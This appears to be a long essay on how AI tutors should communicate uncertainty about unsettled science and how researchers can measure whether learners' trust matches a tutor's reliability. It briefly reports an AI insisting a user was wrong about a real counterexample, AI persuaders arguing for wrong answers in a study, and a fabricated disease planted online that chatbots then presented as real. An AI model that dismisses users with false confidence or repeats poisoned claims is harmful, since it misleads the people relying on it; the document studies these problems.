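Models guess partly because of how developers score them. The Learning Agency's *Where LLMs Fail* summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and testing reward a model for giving an answer over admitting that it doesn't know one. Wineburg and Ziv (2025) write in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* that "I don't know" earns the same score in training as a wrong answer.

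Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns none. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points. Answering then scores better on average than admitting ignorance only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

*Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause. People who prepare training and test data commonly remove ambiguous examples, so models get little practice with cases in which doubt is the right response. In language learning, which the paper studies, a pupil who writes the wrong past tense may not know the form or may have misread the context, and a tutor that confidently picks the wrong explanation can reinforce the mistake.

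Developers can use the consistency of a model's answers to train it to hedge. A developer might ask a model the same question 20 times. If 19 answers agree, the developer trains the model to answer plainly. If 12 agree, the developer trains it to add "I think", and if the answers scatter, to say that it doesn't know. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reports that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that further trains models on how they hedge, made their hedges better calibrated. Relying on consistency can fail when a model has absorbed a popular misconception, because it may repeat the misconception all 20 times.

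Training a model to state its confidence as a percentage usually requires questions with known answers. The penalty for each answer is the square of the gap between the stated percentage and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If a model is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it always states 95%, the penalty rises to 0.27. Over many questions, training pushes the stated percentage towards the model's actual accuracy. It also rewards the model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The selective tutor would average 0.14 if it gave 92% for its plain statements and 37.5% for its hedged ones.

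*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a main target of training, because many faults that seem separate come from the same mismatch between confidence and reality. One of its examples is a model that uses a thousand tokens (word fragments) to reason about 2 + 3.

Developers have no answer key for unsettled science, so the reliability of a tutor's stated confidence about dark energy depends on how well habits it learned on settled questions carry over to unsettled ones. A student faces the same difficulty when she uses the tutor's record in mechanics to judge its claims about cosmology.

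### Whether rapport blunts a hedge

A student who likes her tutor might take "I'm not sure" for modesty and believe the claim anyway. Rapport could also make the hedge more credible. If the tutor has admitted doubts before, she may see it as honest and take both its doubts and its plain statements more seriously. Kim and colleagues found no sign that first-person hedges made an AI seem more trustworthy. Participants rated its ability, benevolence and integrity about the same with hedges as without (3.86 and 3.90 out of 5), but they had seen only eight answers, which is too few to build much rapport.

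Zhou and colleagues tested warmth and hedges together, though only in single replies. In one of their experiments, an AI opened half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" before the usual confident or hesitant phrase. The greetings raised ratings of its warmth by 33%, ratings of its competence by 8% and reliance by 1.7%. The small rise in reliance is an average over confident and hesitant phrases, so it doesn't show whether the greetings made people discount the hesitant ones less. A greeting from an unfamiliar program is also not the same as rapport.

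Researchers could test the effect of rapport itself by giving some learners a warm tutor and others a neutral one for several weeks, then having both tutors make the same claims about a new topic, some hedged and some plain. If rapport weakens the effect of hedging, the difference in acceptance between plain and hedged claims would be smaller among learners with the warm tutor.

Warmth might do more harm by changing when the tutor hedges. People often hedge to be polite, and a friendly tutor may soften its corrections this way too. When a student insists that heavier objects fall faster, "I'm not sure that's quite right" is kind, but it suggests doubt about something physicists have settled. Such a tutor would hedge most when the student is wrong, so its hedges would be a poor guide to its accuracy. Knight and colleagues ask how evaluators could tell appropriate uncertainty from evasiveness,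 and polite hedging makes that harder.

A student's mood may also affect how much uncertainty a tutor expresses. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when users sounded anxious. If tutors behave the same way, a student worried about an exam may get fewer warnings about doubtful claims than a calm student who asks the same question.

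## What a tutor should say about unsettled science

When the physics student asked about dark energy, her tutor said it may be weakening over time. She can't tell from "may" why the tutor is unsure, and she should respond differently depending on the reason. Physicists may not have settled the question. They may have published results that the tutor never learned or has mixed up. Or the answer may have changed since the company trained the tutor.

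| Source of uncertainty | What the tutor could say | What the learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| The field has not settled the matter | "Physicists don't yet know whether dark energy changes. The evidence is suggestive but too weak to decide it." | Hold off believing either answer |
| The model may not know what the field has found | "I don't know these surveys well and may be mixing up their results." | Read the survey's own summary |
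| The matter may have changed since training | "What I know about this ends in early 2026, and there may be newer results." | Search for recent news, or ask the tutor to search |

Training on consistency cannot teach a model to recognize when its knowledge is out of date, because a model trained last year may consistently say a question is open even though mathematicians settled it last week. A tutor therefore can't rely on its confidence to decide when to mention its training date. It should mention the date whenever it calls a problem open, a record unbeaten or a result the latest.

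### A counterexample she can check

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the model Claude Fable.

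Soon afterwards, Cook (2026) reported in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* having asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that the question rested on a mistake, because "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found". Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes another AI that politely refused to believe the news, partly because people constantly claim to have solved famous problems.

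That is a good reason for caution, but not for telling a user he is wrong. Claude did at least ask Cook for a source. A tutor without internet access could say: "I learned this as an open problem, but my information may be out of date. If you have the formula, we can check it together."

The offer is realistic, because the counterexample fits on three lines:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
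 y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The student can start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Every term containing x or y disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, and the three results are:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs give the same output, so no map can reverse this one. She still has to show that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which Cook calls a tedious but simple calculus exercise. She could also run a short program like the one in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

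A tutor that can search should state plainly that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, described the two-dimensional case as open in July 2026, and a tutor should include that date when repeating this.

### A proof she cannot follow

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that researchers lowered the best known value from 3 to about 2.37 over several decades, and that many expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, and on November 24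 it released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

An outdated tutor would tell the student that the best known exponent for matrix multiplication is about 2.37 and that many experts expect 2, which was a good answer in the summer of 2026. A tutor that had seen the news could make a less obvious mistake by telling her that several outside teams have confirmed the new result. They have re-proved only half of it, the upper bound, which means that methods with exponents approaching 9/4 exist. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs an explicit method, though it is far too slow for any matrix that people use in practice. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives another.

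The tutor could also misread *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) as proof that no technique can do better than 9/4. The paper re-proves the upper bound for every number system in which division works, then shows that its own technique cannot give anything better than 9/4. OpenAI's November proof established that limit for all techniques.

A formal proof checked in Lean supports that lower bound. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the proof, which runs to more than 250,000 lines and passed two separate checking programs. The remaining check is whether the formal statement means the same as the English one. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warns that this often takes a human expert. Maier read the statement, which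 is short, and found that it leaves out division. This makes little difference because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems.

A better reply would be: "The exponent is exactly 9/4, so the common guess of 2 was wrong. An OpenAI model proved this in November 2026. The result won't make your computer any faster. The proof is 111 pages long and you won't be able to follow it, but the proof checker Lean has verified the result, and outside researchers have re-proved that 9/4 can be reached. A flaw in how OpenAI stated the theorem for Lean could still change the answer, but that's unlikely."

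For other AI-written mathematics, the tutor should mention whether a proof checker has verified it. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete proofs in Lean, a proof checker, for 42% of them. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The withdrawn proofs had no Lean version, according to Maier. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's general warning that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". Fortnow's list marks which results have a Lean version, so it is more useful to a reader than the warning.

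Experts also accept proofs they have not yet understood. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) expects that it may take years to understand the new solutions, but he now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. His trust resembles the student's trust in her tutor, except that other people have checked the track record behind his.

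### Weaknesses without published methods

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

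This differs from the companies' mathematics and from earlier work in the same field. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Cryptography Engineering describes the attack as extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The December findings have no code that readers could run to check them.

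A tutor that said "AI has broken the encryption that protects your bank account" would be going far beyond the announcement, while one that said "There is no evidence of any weakness" would be ignoring what the companies and the US government have done. Both companies have moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They probably would not take on that work if they doubted the findings, but the earlier date does not show which algorithms are weak.

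Official statements also differ in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in its own notice that day. The two statements may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but a tutor that quoted only one would either alarm the student or reassure her too much.

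She would learn more from this: "Anthropic and OpenAI say they've found weaknesses in some widely used encryption. They haven't said which algorithms are affected or how the attacks work, so you and I can't check it. US agencies are treating it as real. You can keep your software up to date, which is sensible anyway. A list of the affected algorithms would show how serious this is." If the tutor runs on a Claude or GPT model, it should add that one of these companies made the model, so she doesn't count its answer as independent confirmation.

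The student's uncertainty in this case comes from secrecy, which doesn't quite fit any of the three sources of uncertainty. The companies know what they found, and the tutor may know everything they have published, so neither more reading nor a newer model would remove the uncertainty. Ten days before the announcement, Aaronson showed how to handle this. He said he was "virtually certain" that the labs had major results in cryptography but much less sure what they were, and he refused to pass on rumours about the details.

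### A dispute that data may settle

The main evidence about whether dark energy changes comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) describes DESI's map as the largest three-dimensional one ever made, tracking dark energy's influence over 11 billion years. Symmetry's *New DESI results strengthen hints that dark energy may evolve* reports that the analysis used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galactic centres).

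By itself, the map fits the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy is constant. According to EPFL, a Swiss university whose scientists work on DESI, the hints that dark energy changes appear when researchers combine the map with other data, such as observations of exploding stars and of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The combined results favour a changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, below the 5 sigma that physicists usually require before they announce a discovery.

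Sigma measures how far a result lies from what a theory predicts. If dark energy were constant and the scientists had estimated their errors correctly, a gap of at least 2.8 sigma would appear by chance about once in 200 tries. For 4.2 sigma it would be about once in 37,000, and for 5 sigma about once in 1.7 million. A tutor might report 2.8 sigma as "scientists are 99.5% sure that dark energy is changing". This is wrong, because one in 200 is the chance of a gap at least this large if dark energy is constant, not the chance that dark energy is constant. The figure also depends on the error estimates being correct, and an undetected error in one of the combined data sets could produce the same gap.

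The announcements also vary in tone. Berkeley Lab writes of "hints", while a DESI scientist quoted in UKRI's *DESI results suggest dark energy may evolve over time* speaks of "potential cracks" in the standard model. A tutor that copies their wording could sound more or less confident about the same measurement. The sigma range and the 5-sigma threshold are a better guide to how confident it should sound.

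The answer could also change soon. In January 2026 another project, the Dark Energy Survey, combined four ways of studying dark energy. This narrowed the possible models, according to *Dark Energy Survey scientists release new analysis of how the universe expands* (Hjeltman, 2026). Astronomy's *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results* (2026) describes this analysis as only part of the survey's final results.

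### A reply in four parts

All four of the better answers contain the same information: the claim and how firmly it stands, who established it and how, what the learner can check or rely on instead, and what would change the answer. For dark energy, the tutor could put it like this:

"Scientists have found hints that dark energy changes over time, but they haven't confirmed it. The hints come from combining other measurements with data from DESI, a survey that has mapped nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. The DESI map alone fits a constant dark energy. You can't redo the analysis, but you can check my account against DESI's own summary. The hints would become a discovery if the combined result passed five sigma and held up in other surveys. My information ends in early 2026, so it's worth checking for newer results."

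The main advantage of this reply is that it gives the student something to check. Papers such as *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) are too technical for her, but she can find out in five minutes whether DESI reported hints and whether they fell short of a discovery.

Such checks also give her the feedback on cosmology that she has lacked. Suppose that 20% of the tutor's summaries of recent research contain a mistake she would notice by reading the original announcement. If she checks five summaries at random, she has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching at least one mistake. With ten, the chance is about 89%. This would show her how well the tutor reports the physicists' work, though not whether the physicists are right.

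### Length, distrust and skipped text

The four-part reply is about seven times as long as the one sentence the student originally got. Its length and details, such as the survey's name, could make even an invented claim more convincing. A quick search would reveal that a survey was invented, but that protects only students who search at least now and then. A tutor with internet access should therefore confirm the details before it replies and link to the announcement.

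This much detail about everything would be tiresome and unnecessary. If the student sends 30 messages an evening and one in ten concerns recent research, she would get about three long replies. The tutor can answer questions about mechanics without the extra detail.

The best evidence is fairly reassuring for teachers who worry that so much talk of uncertainty will make students distrust science. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the stated uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than figures.

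*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed uncertainty. British readers found the two messages about COVID-19 vaccines equally trustworthy, but trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more than the persuasive one. People who began with neutral or negative views were especially likely to prefer the balanced messages. However, the persuasive message about nuclear power increased support for nuclear power more, even though readers trusted the message less. A company that judged its tutor by how many claims students accept would be tempted to stop it from disclosing uncertainty.

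*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities mostly had neutral or positive ones. A tutor may therefore do less damage by saying "the evidence is at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, and a discovery needs 5" than by saying "experts disagree". Few students know what a sigma is, so the tutor would have to explain it once. It should not hide a real disagreement to protect trust.

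In most of these studies, people read a single message. A student who hears about unsettled results from the same tutor every week might become more cynical, or might come to expect that new research is often provisional. The tutor's reply is also meant to reduce some of the student's trust in a doubtful claim. This does harm only if the distrust spreads to settled science, and the tutor can reduce that risk by stating just as clearly what is settled. For example, the tutor can say that the universe's expansion is accelerating and that scientists disagree about how the cause behaves.

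Learners may also skip most of the reply, as many seem to do with disclaimers and links to sources, so the tutor should use the first sentence to say how settled the claim is. A student who reads only "There are hints that dark energy changes over time, but no discovery" still gets the most important information. Opening with "Dark energy is weakening, although some physicists disagree" would mislead a student who stopped reading before "although."

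### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies already give their models general rules about uncertainty. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, to avoid deliberate vagueness, and to state things plainly where the evidence is clear. By that standard, a tutor should say that the Jacobian conjecture is false, not that "it's complicated," and should not present the weakening of dark energy as settled.

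OpenAI gives more specific instructions in its Model Spec. The 2025 versions list situations in which a model should consider expressing uncertainty, including gaps in its knowledge and information that may be out of date. OpenAI also favours everyday wording, with percentages when a user asks for them. The list comes closer to separating the sources of uncertainty, which would have helped in Cook's conversation.

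In the first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI also ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking works well for questions with known answers but badly for open ones, such as whether dark energy is changing. If a tutor confidently says today that it is, and physicists confirm this in 2035, the tutor's answer will rank highest. But a hedged answer would have been better for the student, because the evidence did not yet justify confidence. Anthropic's request that confidence match the evidence handles this case better.

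Neither company prescribes anything like the four-part reply, so a developer who wants a tutor to use it would have to add it to the tutor's instructions. Anthropic asks Claude not to give the company's interests special weight when it informs people. A tutor built on Claude should therefore be as careful about Anthropic's cryptography announcement as about anyone else's, but the student cannot tell from the tutor's answer whether it was that careful.

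## How to measure whether trust matches reliability

To find out whether the physics student trusts her tutor too much about dark energy, a researcher would have to know how often the tutor is right about such questions. Physicists have not settled them, so there seems to be no answer key. But other people already know whether some claims that a learner cannot check are true, and they will know about others in a year or two.

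It also helps to measure learners' trust separately from the tutor's reliability. The student cannot tell a disputed result from an obscure one that physicists settled decades ago, so a researcher can use obscure but settled claims to study how readily she accepts what she cannot check. Measuring the tutor's reliability on unsettled science requires questions that were still open when the tutor answered them.

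### Where an answer key can come from

| Who knows the answer | Example | What a researcher can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, but not learners | An accepted result in optics that first-year students never meet | Learners' trust | Learners may look it up, and tutors may know it better than they know new research |
| A research team that has not published yet | The result of a finished survey | Learners' trust and the tutor's accuracy | Such results are scarce, and each works only once |
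| Nobody yet | Whether the evidence for changing dark energy will pass 5 sigma by next year | Learners' trust and the tutor's accuracy | The wait is long, and one outcome proves little |
| The experimenter, who made the claim up | The brightness of a galaxy that does not exist | Acceptance of false claims | There are no true claims to compare |

Experts' answers are the easiest to get. Jones and colleagues used questions with expert answers, and first tested their difficulty on 90 other students. These students were right 47% of the time on average, but between 19% and 88% of the time on individual questions. If only 19% of students get a two-option question right, most of them have a wrong belief about it rather than no idea. For a study of claims that learners cannot check, the best questions are those on which similar students do no better than guessing, even with time to work on them.

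Having the tutor tell students false things about real science is an ethical problem because they may repeat the errors in an exam or to a friend. The planted errors in the statistics course also lowered learners' belief in their own ability. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception, and afterwards gave them the correct answer to every question they had attempted. A tutoring study should do the same and avoid medicine, money and anything on the students' syllabus. However, the advance notice may make students more careful than they would be at home.

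Finished but unpublished research is a better test of the tutor. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) used it to test AI systems, without learners. The 11 mathematicians posed ten questions from their own work whose answers they had found but never made public. They posted the answers in encrypted form and made them readable about a week after releasing the questions. Now that anyone can read the answers, the questions can't be used for this test again, and a typical mathematician might produce only a few like them in a year.

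Marking also takes a lot of expert labour. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) needed about 30 expert referees to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems to a second set of ten problems. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. A learner with a strong model may therefore be able to solve an unpublished mathematics problem. Unpublished measurements, such as telescope readings, are safer because no model can deduce them.

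A study of learners would need permission from the team that owns the result, and it should not use a result that people could trade on, such as the outcome of a drug trial. If the researcher randomly gives each learner either the true result or a false one, no learner can leak the answer with any confidence. The companies that run the models could also leak it. When the mathematicians tried out their first set of questions, they turned off training on their data, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

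Researchers can also test trust with predictions, waiting for the answer instead of hiding it from learners. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) included forecasting questions in a quiz on which a persuader argued for right and wrong answers. In a tutoring study, half the learners could hear one prediction and half the opposite, so half will have heard a true one whatever happens. The researcher needs many predictions because a single outcome can't show whether a learner's confidence was justified. An event with a 70% chance of happening fails to happen three times in ten, and a learner who was 70% sure of it was still right to be.

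Having the tutor make predictions is the mildest form of deception, because nobody knows at the time which ones are false. Predictions could still harm learners who act on them before the outcome is known, so share prices and new medical treatments are unsuitable topics.

Invented claims are certain to be false, and no learner can have heard them before. But a learner who rejects all of them might be a good judge or might reject everything, so the researcher has to mix in true claims that are just as obscure.

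Invented claims can also spread beyond the study. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how a Swedish team made up an eye condition called bixonimania and put two blog posts and two research reports about it online in early 2024. By April, Copilot and Gemini were describing it as real, and some scientists later cited the reports, even though at least one report stated that the whole paper was made up. Researchers running a tutoring study should keep their invented claims off the internet, use a model whose provider does not store the conversations, and tell learners which claims were invented as soon as the study allows. They should also check later that learners remember the correction.

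For most questions about warmth and rapport, I would expect expert-settled claims to give the best return, since researchers can collect hundreds of them.

 

Unpublished results and predictions are worth their extra cost when the aim is to measure how often the tutor is right about new research.

### Acceptance and the weight given to advice

The simplest measures are the share of true claims that learners accept and the share of false claims that they accept. A researcher needs both rates. If a learner accepts 60% of false claims, she may be gullible about everything or poor at telling true claims from false ones, and only her response to true claims can show which.

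The acceptance rate also includes people who would have given the same answer without the tutor. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people who answered alone were right 70% of the time, so many of those who agreed with a truthful persuader did not need persuading. Researchers can account for this by showing the same claims to a comparison group without a tutor, or by asking people for an answer before the advice and counting how many switch.

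Some people who are unsure would switch anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated how many:

chance of switching without persuasion = (1 − confidence in the first answer) / 2

The rate at which people switch answers by chance ranges from zero for those who are certain to half for those who have no idea. On the last question of the first experiment, this rate averaged 40%, and 61% of students followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times, which is only about 21 points above chance.

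For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tutor's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the student guesses that DESI has mapped 5 million galaxies and quasars, the tutor tells her 15 million, and she changes her answer to 12 million. She has moved 7 million of the 10 million between her guess and the tutor's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.7. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tutor, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The formula does not work if her first guess equals the tutor's figure. Whether a high weight is good depends on whether the tutor was right.

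These measures come from experiments in which an adviser gives one recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that such measures fit conversations with language models badly. An answer can be partly right, and its influence can build up over many turns without the person ever making a clear decision. A student might believe the tutor about what DESI measured but not about what the measurement means. Researchers can partly address this by splitting each reply into single claims and asking about each one separately.

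### Confidence compared with accuracy

Acceptance treats a hesitant yes and a firm yes alike. If learners also state how likely each claim is to be true, researchers can calculate a Brier score, which is the squared-gap penalty that developers can use to train a model's confidence:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. The formula works for a tutor's stated confidence as well as for a learner's.

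Suppose a tutor says it is 90% sure of each of 50 claims and is right on 35 of them, or 70%. Its confidence is 20 points too high. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25, which is what it would have scored by saying "50%" every time. If it had said "70%" every time, it would have scored 0.21. The 0.04 difference is the square of the 20-point gap (0.2²).

Fifty claims are too few for a precise estimate. A tutor that got 35 of 50 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy from 56% to 81%, so the real gap between trust and accuracy could be as small as 9 points or as large as 34. Published studies have the same problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) used 99 short-answer questions per model, and only five of the claims in its check of longer answers contradicted the evidence.

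When a tutor states different levels of confidence, the usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calls the standard measure. The researcher sorts claims into groups by stated confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of claims in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

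The tutor in the example has only one group, so its calibration error is 0.20.

A tutor can have a low calibration error overall even if its confidence is wrong on every subject, because the errors can cancel out. A learner's trust can be right on average but wrong on each subject in the same way. Suppose half the questions are on mechanics and half on cosmology. A tutor that says it is 80% sure of every answer has a calibration error of zero if it gets 95% of the mechanics questions and 65% of the cosmology questions right. This pattern is realistic, because Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Researchers should calculate the error separately for each subject. Even then, as *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out, a model can score perfectly by always stating its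 average accuracy.

A learner's trust has to be measured separately from the tutor's calibration. If a tutor that is right 70% of the time says it is 90% sure, a student who puts the chance that it is right at 72% has corrected for almost all of its overconfidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues more generally that researchers have to measure what people do as well as whether a model's confidence is accurate. People may also give a precise number too much weight even when the model is well calibrated on average.

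### What trust questionnaires miss

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, because the question takes a minute and needs no answer key. But a score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with an accuracy of 80%, so it can't show whether trust is too high. Asking students how many of the tutor's next ten claims about cosmology they expect to be true is more useful.

Learners may also use a source more even though they trust it less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often. They were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a person, and the AI was available at two in the morning. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the study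 relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. Still, a questionnaire about trust would have recorded low trust in AI and missed how much they depended on it.

In Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, students' ratings of their advisers did not match how often they followed them. Students noticed that an adviser that had always been right made fewer errors than one that had always been wrong, rating the frequency of errors at 3.0 out of 7 for the first and 4.0 for the second. Yet they followed both about equally often in the last conversation. A researcher who had only the ratings would have seen that students could tell the advisers apart, but not that this made no difference to whose advice they followed.

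Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people behave as they do. They should come after the measures of acceptance, so that questions about trust do not prompt learners to be more careful.

### Readiness to accept and ability to tell

Suppose learners with a neutral tutor accept 80% of its true claims and 40% of its false ones, while learners with a warm tutor accept 90% and 60%. Warmth may have made learners worse at telling true claims from false ones, or only more willing to accept any claim. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately.

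The theory assumes that every claim seems more or less plausible to the learner, and that true claims seem more plausible on average. Plausibility varies in a bell curve around each average. The learner accepts any claim above some threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

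d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of true claims that the learner accepts, and F is the share of false claims that she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25. A negative c means she leans towards accepting claims, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them.

| Tutor | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
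|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Warm | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Discrimination barely changes, while the criterion falls by almost half a standard deviation. Warmth has made these learners more willing to accept claims but hardly any worse at telling true claims from false ones. If they had accepted 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones, d′ would have dropped to 0.59. An experiment that used only false claims could not distinguish these two cases.

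Whether the lower threshold harms learners depends on how accurate the tutor is. With the warm tutor, they accept 10 more of every 100 true claims and 20 more of every 100 false ones. If the tutor makes 100 claims and is right on 90, they gain 9 true beliefs and 2 false ones. If it is right on 60, they gain 6 true and 8 false. The benefit and harm are equal when the tutor is right two thirds of the time, if a false belief is as bad as a true one is good. The same shift could therefore help the physics student in mechanics and harm her in cosmology.

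Liu and colleagues' quiz shows a similar pattern in real data. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, who earned money for success, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. These averages give a d′ (how well people told right from wrong) of about 1.31 for Claude and 1.42 for humans, and a c (lower means readier to agree) of about −0.55 for Claude and −0.33 for humans. Compared with human persuaders, Claude mostly made people readier to agree, and they were only slightly worse at telling when it was wrong.

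People can also be too reluctant to take an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject both. Explanations from the AI brought no clear overall improvement. But most of this advice was a label or a probability, and a tutor that argues for its answer in conversation may be much harder to resist.

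The theory assumes that d′ stays the same when willingness to say yes changes. This is only approximately true, at least for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts were written by AI, after telling them either that such texts were rare or that they were common. This mainly moved the criterion, but d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. If people are similar, a change of 0.07 in d′ means little.

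Learners who accept every claim also pose a practical problem, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of claims. A learner who accepts all five true claims then has an acceptance rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

### A trial of warmth and weeks of contact

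No experiment so far has randomly varied both the tutor's warmth and the length of contact, then measured how often learners accept true and false claims. Such a trial could work as follows.

All learners take the same ten-week online mechanics course, with an answer key for the exercises. Half of them, chosen at random, have an AI tutor from the first day, and the others get it at the start of week nine. By then everyone has studied the same physics for the same time, and the groups differ only in how long they have had the tutor. Kirk and colleagues had a single-session group but did not assign people to it at random. Within each group, half the learners get a warm tutor and half a neutral one.

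In weeks nine and ten, the tutor makes ten test claims in each of ten sessions. Learners could check half of the claims with a calculation or a simple experiment, and only experts could check the other half. In each half, 40 are true and 10 are false. Every claim has a true and a false version, and each learner gets one at random, so that no claim is more convincing simply because of its subject. The claims should come from a large pool, because a result based on the same ten falsehoods might not apply to others.

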